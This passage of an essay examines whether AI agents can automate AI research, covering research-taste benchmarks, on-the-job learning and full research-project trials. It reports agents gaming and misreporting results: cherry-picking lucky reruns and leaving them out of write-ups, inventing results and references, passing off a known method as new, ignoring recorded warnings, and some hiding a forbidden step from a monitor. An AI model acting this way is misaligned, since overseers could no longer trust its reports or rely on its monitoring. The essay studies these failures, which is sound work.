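Mule and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to try to make the model explain its choices, rewarding correct predictions and a fixed format. One version stopped giving reasons while still receiving the reward for format. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. Another version was still about 71 percent accurate but tended to give superficial reasons, such as calling one idea "more recent" when neither description gave a date. A third version, first trained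 on some written explanations, kept giving coherent reasons at about the same accuracy.

A company could rank ideas with a good predictor that can't explain its predictions, much as it might trust an experienced researcher's hunches. But researchers would find it hard to tell when an idea was of a kind the predictor's training didn't cover.

### Ideas that only look good on paper

Earlier studies by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto showed why predicting results matters. In 2024 they recruited more than 100 language researchers to compare ideas from people and from language models, and in 2025 they published a study of what happened when researchers carried out such ideas. Tong and colleagues conclude from the human evaluations that models can generate novel ideas but often can't tell a promising direction from a trivial one that only looks new. Mule and colleagues cite the 2025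 study as evidence that such ideas often bring no improvement in practice.

The 33 unpublished pairs in Wen and colleagues' test come from this work. About half of the ideas came from an AI agent and the rest from researchers, and the model had to predict whether each would beat an existing method. No model could have read the results. The model got 21 of the 33 pairs right (63.6 percent), but someone choosing at random would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

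Testing each of these ideas took researchers an average of 103 hours. At that rate, one person would need about 300 years to produce results for 6,000 new ideas, which is why researchers rely on published results.

### Learning taste from citations

Citations are an easier signal to collect, and they show how many other researchers found a paper worth mentioning. *TastyBench*, an early research update from December 2025, tests whether models can predict how quickly papers gather citations. The models read summaries of 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and compared them two at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even with longer summaries. *TastyBench* concludes that the models lack superhuman taste, but it has no human scores for comparison, so it can't show whether they are worse than people.

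Tong and colleagues trained models on a checkable task, predicting which of two papers had more citations. They made about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. A model read the titles and abstracts and got a reward if it chose the more cited paper. Training raised their best model's accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent without this training.

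The improvement held up in several harder tests. On papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs, the model rose from 71.7 to 83.1 percent. It also improved when both papers came from the same researcher, so it had not merely learned to favour famous names. A separate version trained only on computer science gained 9.3 points in that field, 6.5 in physics and 3.4 in mathematics. Some of what this version learned about judging papers therefore applied to other fields, but the result doesn't show that training on coding improves judgment.

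Citation counts reflect popularity as well as quality. In one example, the model correctly predicted that a new optimisation method would attract more citations than a method for making training data, giving as one reason that optimisation methods stay useful for longer. That is a sensible prediction about the field, but an AI company may gain more from a direction that everyone else has overlooked. The contrast with *TastyBench* also suggests that spotting a popular subject is easier than ranking papers on the same subject. But Tong and colleagues also found gains on pairs with closely matched topics, so subject matter doesn't explain all of the gains.

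They then used a model trained to judge papers to train a second model to propose follow-up ideas. The second model wrote several proposals for each paper, the judge compared every pair, and each proposal's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Three other AI models preferred the larger trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5 percent of the time, but nobody carried out any of the ideas. Si and colleagues' work suggests that proposals that impress a reader can still fail, and a model trained to win comparisons may learn to write impressive proposals.

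*TIGER* and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, both from autumn 2026, present methods meant to learn the taste of individual researchers. If this worked well, a company could try to copy the judgment of its best people, the standard an SAR must meet.

### Choosing the next step in an investigation

Research also involves many smaller decisions, such as what to check next when a training run keeps crashing. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on such decisions at moments when the researcher went off course, and a Claude model judged its suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. The judge was shown how each session had ended, so it had evidence of what the researcher's choice led to but could only estimate where the suggestion would have led.

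Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had already been strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. This makes it less likely that the judge simply favours AI. It also allows a rough estimate for ordinary work. If a share *s* of researchers' decisions are like the strong ones and the rest are like the detours, the model wins

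0.20 · *s* + 0.64 · (1 − *s*)

of the time. With equal numbers of each, that is 42 percent. The model would win half the time only if fewer than about a third of researchers' decisions were strong. Real decisions don't fall neatly into two groups, but the calculation shows how little the 64 percent reveals about who has better judgment overall.

The improvement between models, from 51 percent five months earlier, is better evidence for transfer, because the models also got better at coding over that period. But successive models differ in size, data and training, so coding practice may not be the cause. A cleaner test would take two identical copies of a model, give one extra coding practice, and compare their research decisions.

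### Agreeing with experts and with the field

Some tests use people's opinions where results don't exist yet. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to choose between pairs of research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark kept only the choices they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues estimate that a researcher would agree with 77 percent of the 92 remaining choices. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60 percent.

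With 92 pairs, the score could be off by about ten points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing. A model can also agree with experts and still be wrong. In Wen and colleagues' test, the experts agreed with the majority view 75 percent of the time, and the majority was right less than half the time. A commenter on *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues' benchmark, also doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

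*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 from four areas of AI research, asked them for research proposals, and compared the proposals with papers from 2026. The proposals matched the papers much more often in the problem they addressed than in the concrete approach they took.

This does not show that models have better strategic taste than tactical taste, because the researchers had already given the models a direction, and a field usually has far fewer popular problems than possible approaches to them. A model can also match the field by following its trends, which does not require judging whether the next popular problem is worth solving.

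### Judgment or recall

A model that has already read an experiment's result can appear to have excellent research judgment. The tests differ in how well they rule this out.

| Test | Choice | What counts as right | Could the model have read the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Which of two methods works better | Benchmark results | Unlikely, since one or both ideas were newer than its training data |
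| Mule and colleagues | Which of two methods works better | Leaderboard scores | Possibly, since the scores were public |
| Tong and colleagues | Which of two papers gets more citations | Citation counts | Possibly for older papers, but not for those published after the model's release |
| *TastyBench* | Which papers gather citations fastest | Citation counts over time | Possibly, though the models still did badly |
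| Anthropic | What to do next in an investigation | The opinion of a model that knew the outcome | Unlikely, since the sessions were private |
| Baig and colleagues | Which safety proposal is better | Experts' preferences | Unlikely, since the experts made their choices for the test |
| *IdeaTaste* | Which problem and approach to pursue | Papers from 2026 | Not for the two models trained before 2026 |

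Even checking whether a model has memorised a paper is difficult. A commenter on *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research* noticed that it listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper from December 2025, although the model was released in October 2025.

Among tests where models probably weren't recalling the answers, those of tactical choices show the clearest gains, and the largest gain came from training a model directly on such choices. Wen and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples to raise their model's score from 52 to 77 percent. An AC could produce many more examples, including the failures that papers leave out, by coding and running the experiments itself. This would remove the need for most of the 300 years of human work, though the experiments would still need chips. Tactical taste could therefore improve quickly once an AC existed, or even earlier if companies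 already keep good records of their experiments.

This would improve strategic taste less. An AC could write the code for two competing research directions, but comparing them would still take hundreds or thousands of experiments and give the model only one example.

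## Whether AI systems can learn a project as they work on it

Some of a researcher's judgment comes from knowing one project well. Suppose the team that sorted its training text by difficulty has been working on the project for six months. The researcher now knows that one test gives inflated scores on short passages, that a promising idea failed in March only because of a bug, and that editing a certain file breaks something that seems unrelated. Hardly any of this is written down, so an equally talented new colleague would make worse choices for weeks.

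AI systems mostly remain like that new colleague. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience gained while working. If an SAR needs continual learning and present methods can't provide it, the gap between AC and SAR could include the time it takes to invent a method that can.

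### Patel's argument and Kokotajlo's concession

Dwarkesh Patel made this argument about office work in general in a June 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show, and rated them five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, study their own failures and make small improvements with practice. A user who wants a model to improve can only rewrite its instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written advice.

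Models adapt within a session. When Patel writes an essay with one, its suggestions improve after he has rewritten a few paragraphs, but it loses that improvement when the session ends. Summaries carry over only part of what the model learned. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid optimisations it had worked out with Patel because the summary left out the reasons for them.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does. In a December 2025 update on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

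Daniel Kokotajlo expects faster progress but concedes part of the argument. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods but finds those about continual learning and data efficiency (how much a model learns from each example) especially plausible. He wouldn't be surprised if AI had so far come only a small fraction of the way to the human level in these areas. He also thinks AI might reach that level within a few years, or might automate AI research without reaching it. Companies could retrain their models often, give them huge file systems and pool the experience of all the copies in use.

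In a 2025 reply to Patel's essay, Kokotajlo gave even odds that continual learning would arrive by the end of 2028. He expected an SC in early 2028 and thought it would speed up research so much that an advance that had seemed due in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. This forecast depends on his and Lifland's guess that an SC would make research five times faster. If an SC only doubled the pace, four years of research would still take two years.

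Ryan Greenblatt also replied, arguing that the difference between how people and AI learn is one of degree. People learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning can work the same way. AI systems are worse at judging their own results and learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt expects them to compensate with far more practice, and thinks full automation of AI research will probably come before AI matches the best people at learning on the job.

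### What experienced developers knew about their code

A trial of AI coding tools gives some evidence of how much unwritten knowledge matters. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR study of 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI allowed. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

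Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. One was that the AI lacked knowledge of the code that nobody had written down. One developer compared AI to a new contributor who makes changes in the wrong place. Another knew that a certain line had to stay because of an unusual case involving older versions, and found such things very hard to explain to the model. AI also slowed developers more on familiar kinds of tasks.

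The 19 percent slowdown reflects more than the value of unwritten knowledge. The projects were also large, averaging over a million lines of code, and developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some of the missing knowledge was also easy to supply. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says that stored instructions would have prevented some of the trouble, and admits being too lazy to write them.

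The slowdown is also out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
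| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the newer estimates rules out zero effect, but METR thinks they are probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial missed work that AI helps with most. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially.

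The newer models' weights didn't change as they worked on these projects either. If the speed-up is real, better general skill probably made up for some of the missing knowledge. An agent that searches code well can find where a change belongs, but it can't find the reason for an odd line if nobody recorded it.

### Long contexts, notes and summaries

The simplest substitute for lasting learning is to keep the whole history of the work in the model's context, the text it can take in at once. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this on series of related problems. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing names, and it scores higher if it needs fewer searches. Once it learns how the database stores prices, it should need fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent learned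 becomes wrong.

Asawa and colleagues compare each system with a copy of itself that has no memory of earlier problems:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25 percent, because it gained 15 of the 60 points still available. The highest gain was 25.4 percent, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. The same model gained 18.2 percent when it kept its own notes. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6 percent and cost the most to run. Agents often relied too heavily on the latest problem or kept early mistaken beliefs despite feedback. The maximum score may be out of reach for any learner, so the best system didn't necessarily miss three-quarters of what it could have learned.

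A long project eventually outgrows an agent's context window, and the agent then has to work from summaries or look things up. Tests of memory for coding agents have had mixed results. *VibeMemBench* (2026) used 111 tasks from 90 software projects, along with 3,634 records of earlier work on them. The records held useful experience, but 11 of 12 combinations of a model and a memory system did no better than the model without memory. In *MemDev-Bench* (2026), memory consistently helped agents solve tasks they had failed without it. Both results could hold if memory also misleads agents on tasks they would otherwise have solved.

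Memory may do more to save AI systems effort than to let them do harder work. With *CoReMem* (2026), a memory method for successive tasks on one code base, systems solved on average 41 percent more tasks for the same amount of text processed.

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) found something similar in machine-learning research. They gave five agents related problems in series of three to five, normally with 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from problem to problem, while another started afresh every time. After a quarter of the time, the copies with experience led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline their average lead was 1.2 points, and the experienced copy was still ahead for only two of the five agents.

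Part of the early lead may come from having working code to reuse. An agent scored zero until it submitted a valid solution, and with experience, two of the agents reached that point about nine minutes sooner. Most of the comparisons also use only a single pair of runs.

The early lead matters more when experiments take more time and computing power. An agent whose tests are quick and need little computing power can rediscover what it has forgotten, as these agents mostly did before the deadline. If every test takes a day on scarce chips, a company may never run enough of them for the forgetful agent to catch up.

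*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers professional assignments with five levels, each building on the ones before. The best system completed all five levels in 23.3 percent of the assignments. Some of the failures on the rest may reflect missing skill more than failure to learn. Feedback and a chance to revise raised completion by a median of only 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems, which is a more direct sign of weak learning.

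### Training on the company's own records

A company could also put experience into the weights by training its model further on the company's code, logs and results. The main attraction, which *Cortex* (2026) describes, is that knowledge in the weights can influence a model's reasoning without the system first having to recognize that it is relevant and look it up. A researcher's suspicion that a number is wrong seems to work like this, since she feels it before she remembers the reason.

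But training on new material can overwrite old skills, and a model must sometimes replace part of what it knows without losing the rest. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on a small model, Qwen3-8B. The model had to learn to use tools, then answer questions about finance, then biology. In a separate test, it had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia.

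| Method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the model's prompt or playbook | Learned a new task quickly | Often lost the gain when the next task came |
| Further training guided by the model's own earlier version | Kept old skills while adding new ones | Struggled to replace outdated facts |
| Reinforcement learning | Replaced outdated facts best | Sensitive to errors in the reward |
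| Compressing context, or adjusting weights briefly for each input | Used context more efficiently | Hardly improved at new tasks |

One prompt method improved accuracy on the finance questions by almost 40 percent but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Leading models may do better than the small one tested, but the trade-off matters for AI research because each new version of the training software makes some old lessons wrong. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), a July survey, still lists lasting memory without full retraining among the field's central open problems.

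Mistaken lessons are also harder to remove from weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a written record is much easier to trace, expire or delete than something a model has absorbed. If a team discovers that a bug spoiled a month of experiments, it can delete them from its notes. If a model has trained on them, the team may need to restore an earlier version and train it again.

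In *AI 2027*, the company gets around its models' slow learning by training them further every week, and later every day, partly on records of their work. This could spread lessons quickly, but one project may produce only a few hundred experiments in several months. How much a model could learn from so few depends on its data efficiency, the other limit that Kokotajlo concedes.

### Twelve weeks on Amazon's book recommendations

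A team at Amazon tried relying on written notes over a twelve-week project. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Karpathy's loop to run more than 220 experiments on two systems for recommending books. One system looked for books that the same customer might buy, and each of its experiments took 9 to 19 hours on several chips. The other sorted similar books into groups, and its experiments took 6 to 52 minutes.

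The agents had a log of experiments, the best program so far, and a file of instructions and findings. This file passed automatically from one job to the next on the slower system, while a person updated it between runs on the faster one. Later runs on the faster system kept the design choices found in earlier ones. On the slower system, the engineers' hand-tuned version included the customer's next purchase among six suggestions 3.79 percent of the time. The agents raised this to 6.90 percent on the best test date and 6.18 percent on average over 11 dates.

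The agents followed lessons from failures less reliably. The file for the faster system contained a warning that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting, and an instruction not to test it again. The agent still tested it at least six times, arguing that the circumstances were different. On the slower system, the agents wasted about five of some 60 experiments on settings already recorded as failures. At 9 to 19 hours each, five full runs would take 45 to 95 hours.

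Chandran and colleagues blame both the limited context and the agents' habit of finding reasons to try again. More storage would not stop that habit, because the warning was already in the file. A simple program could reject any run of 100 epochs, but a permanent ban might be a mistake, because training that overfits with one design may work with another. Reinforcement learning, for example, did little for early language models and a great deal for later ones. An experienced researcher who remembers why something failed can tell when the reason no longer applies.

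This is one team's experience, and the agents on the slower system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which are no longer Anthropic's best models. The agents also rarely changed direction without outside help, a separate weakness that better notes might not fix.

### Whether agents could write everything down

AI agents can keep records more easily than METR's developers could. Their commands, code and results are already text, so a company can save everything and let every copy of an agent read it. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes research agents that turn such records into playbooks of procedures that work and known dead ends. The agents' experiments ran more reliably as the playbooks matured. Patel expects text summaries to be brittle mainly outside software engineering, so his saxophone comparison applies less to AI research than to editing a podcast.

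Written notes can also stay useful when a different model replaces the one that wrote them. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan and Taylor (2026) had Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 turn feedback into written rules. Both models improved as the rules accumulated, and each also did better with the other's rules than with none. Tablan and Taylor work for The Memory Company, so they have a stake in the result.

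New models now arrive every few months, which may reduce the need for each one to retain what it learns as it works. A new model may work out from the code what an older one learned by trial and error, and the company can include its recent records in the new model's training. Notes would then only have to cover work done since that training. Training on records should work well for knowledge that many projects share, such as how the company's training software tends to fail. It helps less with a project that began after the model's training ended.

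An agent that saves everything still has to find the right record and use it well. The memory systems in *VibeMemBench* mostly failed to give agents useful experience that was in the records, and Amazon's agent ignored a warning it had been given. Qin and colleagues also conclude that keeping experience and using it are separate abilities. Better general judgment might improve an agent's use of experience without any change to its weights, which is a reason to doubt that an SAR requires human-like continual learning.

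An AC would need much of this ability too, because it has to replace coding staff who know their own code. Poor learning on the job would therefore delay both the AC and the SAR. It would lengthen the gap between them only where research takes more project knowledge than coding does, such as knowledge of which results to distrust. An advance in continual learning could close the gap quickly. Patel expects AI systems that can learn on the job to combine what all their copies learn, so a lesson from one experiment could soon improve choices in every other project at the company.

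## What happened when AI agents were given whole research projects

Tests of memory or of single choices leave out much of what makes research hard. A project involves dozens of decisions, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones, so an agent can do well on isolated choices and still fail at most projects. Suppose a project needs 20 correct decisions and an agent gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It will get all 20 right in only about 12 percent of projects, or about 36 percent if it notices and repairs half of its mistakes.

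In 2025 and 2026, several teams had AI agents do complete research projects. These tests come closest to measuring the gap between an AC and an SAR, because the agents could already do much of the coding, so their failures should show what else research requires. But none of the agents was an AC, so some of the failures may still be due to coding.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Researchers at Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute designed what they call a shadow evaluation. They ask an agent to answer the main question of a paper that is not yet public, then have the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have read the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

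In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two projects based on papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One project was to find out whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits separately by changing its weights. The other was to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of API credit (prepaid use of the model), additional credit for renting chips, and internet access.

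The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done nearly all the engineering without help. They repaired faulty chip rentals, ran hundreds of experiments and collected reviews by email. People had to solve only one technical problem, a bug in OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

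The agents also started with good ideas, which both graders found similar to their own early approaches. The trouble began when experiments gave disappointing results. The agent working on the detector dropped all six approaches it considered within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist. One grader, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful tests. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

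Both agents relied on small tests with artificial or hand-picked data, which can easily miss a good idea. If such a test detects a good idea only 40 percent of the time, an agent that drops every idea after one failed test will lose 60 percent of its good ones, while an agent that drops an idea only after it fails three independent tests will lose about 22 percent. The agents could have afforded more tests. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, they spent $1,130 and $1,235 of their API credit.

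Each agent could also send drafts to a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and to outside reviewing tools. The copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the graders later raised. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but they didn't redesign the experiments or start again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool.

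Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might help train better researchers, if AI can judge research better than it can produce it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

To find out whether the model or OpenClaw was at fault, they repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own coding agent. This agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write. It did better in finding a real dataset to test on, but otherwise made most of the same mistakes, including running experiments too small to support a conclusion.

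These projects tested tactical taste but not strategic taste, because the graders had supplied the questions. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative findings. They also had far less time than the original researchers. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the graders objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments, and the Claude agents left most of their credit unspent.

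### Looking for a better training method

InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, relies more on automatic scores. An agent must invent a way to improve a language model after pretraining that beats a strong existing method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, and the first two models tested had never seen the paper.

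Those two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and no internet access. Epoch AI expressed their results as a share of SDPO's gain over the existing method. For example, if the existing method scores 50 and SDPO scores 60, a new method that scores 53.5 achieves 35 percent of the gain.

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 percent, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared methods at similar training times and left out improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

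Both models claimed more than they had achieved. They trained repeatedly with nearly identical settings and reported the luckier results. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average be about 1.5 points above its true level. The transcripts show that both models recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. Both also described their methods in detail as if they were new and useful. A company that delegated research to such agents would have to check every result, which would limit how much time the agents saved.

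### Why knowing the method was not enough

While Epoch AI was finishing its report, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO, got several negative results and gave up. Epoch AI also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

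The agents failed even when they were given the idea, which suggests that they also had trouble with execution, the part that the engineering view expects AI to master first. A new method often performs badly at first, and the researcher must work out whether the idea is wrong, the code has a bug or some setting needs changing. The original experiments had already shown that SDPO could work on this task, so bad results gave Fable 5.1 reason to look for a mistake in its own version.

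The shadow evaluations, where agents did the engineering well, seem to contradict this because they tested a different kind of engineering. Agents there had to get experiments to run, while InnovationEval required them to make a method perform as well as it had for its inventors. A company's coding staff has to do both, and so would an AC. InnovationEval therefore gives some evidence that coding itself was not fully automated, as well as evidence about the gap between automating coding and automating AI research.

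Other explanations are possible. A model may remember the main idea of a paper and forget important details. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5's help with AI research may also have lowered its score. SDPO is a demanding standard, because it had already succeeded when it was published. Most human attempts to beat a strong method probably fail too. A fairer comparison would give other researchers the same task and the same 3,000 GPU-hours.

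### Papers that impress reviewers

Agents have looked more capable when reviewers judged only the finished paper. In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The system had come up with the idea, run the experiments and written the paper.

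The workshop accepted about 70 percent of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have been accepted. Even if each of Sakana's three papers had only a 20 percent chance, at least one would be accepted almost half the time. The result shows that a system could produce a complete paper of roughly workshop standard, but it is weak evidence of how reliably it could do so.

Zochi, a system from the company Intology, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues add that developers can submit many such papers and announce only the acceptances. Conference decisions also depend partly on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated.

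Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, examined the code and logs behind papers written by AI agents. In their test, ResearchArena, three coding agents each had to think of an idea, test it and write it up, three times in each of 13 areas of computer science. They produced 117 papers at a cost of about $9 each.

| Agent and model | Score from an AI reviewer that saw only the paper (0 to 10) | Drop in score when AI reviewers also saw the code and logs | Papers with results that did not match the agent's own records | Papers with invented references |
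|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 0.85 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 0.42 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 4.24 | 0.86 | 77% | 72% |

After checking the experiments, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference. The first reviewer had scored Claude Code's papers about as high as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, which it gave 5.42, but it was bad at telling good papers from weaker ones. It scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher.

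The papers had other problems besides invented results. Codex rarely invented anything, but most of its weak papers relied on experiments that were too small, often with a single model and a single small dataset. Other agents left out parts of the experiments they had planned.

A budget of $9 is tiny for a research project. But when Zhang and colleagues repeated the projects that needed AI chips on more powerful hardware, the problem remained, and they ruled out computing power as the bottleneck. Kimi Code, which invented the most, spent only about four hours on each paper and did not use all the computing time it had for experiments.

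*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) tested strategic taste more directly by having an agent choose its own questions. The agent produced five papers. AI reviewers judged them acceptable or borderline for a workshop but too weak for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody had compared these reviewers' verdicts with human decisions, and the ResearchArena results give reason to suspect the verdicts were too generous. People also still had some influence over the direction, because changing the one- or two-sentence description of the research area changed the kind of research the agent did.

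### Agents that corrected faults in other models

Anthropic got much better results when it gave agents a set of problems with measurable solutions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults of language models, such as deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct one fault at a time in small models.

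Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's methods and scores before they tried again.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, and the overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give an overall score of about 0.43, the cube root of their product. A method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving results on one benchmark and neglecting the others. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's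 general abilities.

The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their leading methods also improved the models' behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke each fault, the trained models did better in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method won on all seven. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

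The comparison is unfair to the researchers, who never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 tries. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. The scoring rule disadvantages untested ideas, because a bad result on one benchmark cancels gains on the rest.

Another comparison is more informative about taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and 30 from directions the agents chose. The runs that started from human ideas did no better, perhaps because a half-hour test is enough to expose a bad first choice. The agents with the most varied ideas did not do better either.

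The monitors caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 recorded attempts, and Chen and colleagues excluded those attempts. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others made training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the monitor. The true share may be higher, since the monitors may have missed some cases.

The methods may also be useful on larger models. In an early trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the unfinished version scored close to the released model on the ten faults. Nobody measured other faults, so this doesn't show that it is as safe as the released model.

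People had already done an important part of the research by choosing the ten faults and building tests for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much safety research lacks such tests. Without them, agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Success on the ten faults doesn't show how agents would do on that kind of research.

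### Small samples and older models

Two rejected papers don't rule out that agents sometimes succeed. An agent with a 30 percent chance of writing an acceptable paper, the collaborators' median estimate beforehand, would still fail twice in a row 49 percent of the time. InnovationEval has the same weakness, since it used a single human discovery for comparison.

Larger tests have found similar problems. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined 800 runs by eight agent systems on 100 research tasks from seven fields. The main kinds of failure appeared in all eight systems, though some systems invented results far more often than others. An AI judge classified the failures, and the researchers compared its classifications with those of human experts on only 50 runs. The study makes it less likely that the failures in the shadow evaluations were just bad luck, but it doesn't show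 how often an agent produces good research.

The graders in the shadow evaluations may also have been biased, since they knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers who ran the test also think that runaway self-improvement is unlikely in the near future. They recruited collaborators with other views and released the reviews and logs so that others could check their interpretation. Some of the graders' complaints don't depend on taste. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, and the table-data agent drew a sweeping conclusion from a few failed tests.

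A reader of the essay in Normal Tech objected that the test measured the model and its software together. OpenClaw may have contributed to the problems, since a bug in it forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and each restart erased some of the agent's working memory. But the run with 14 restarts had much the same problems as the run with five, and so did the run in Codex. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the software after some trial runs. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples, and these changes did not solve the main problems.

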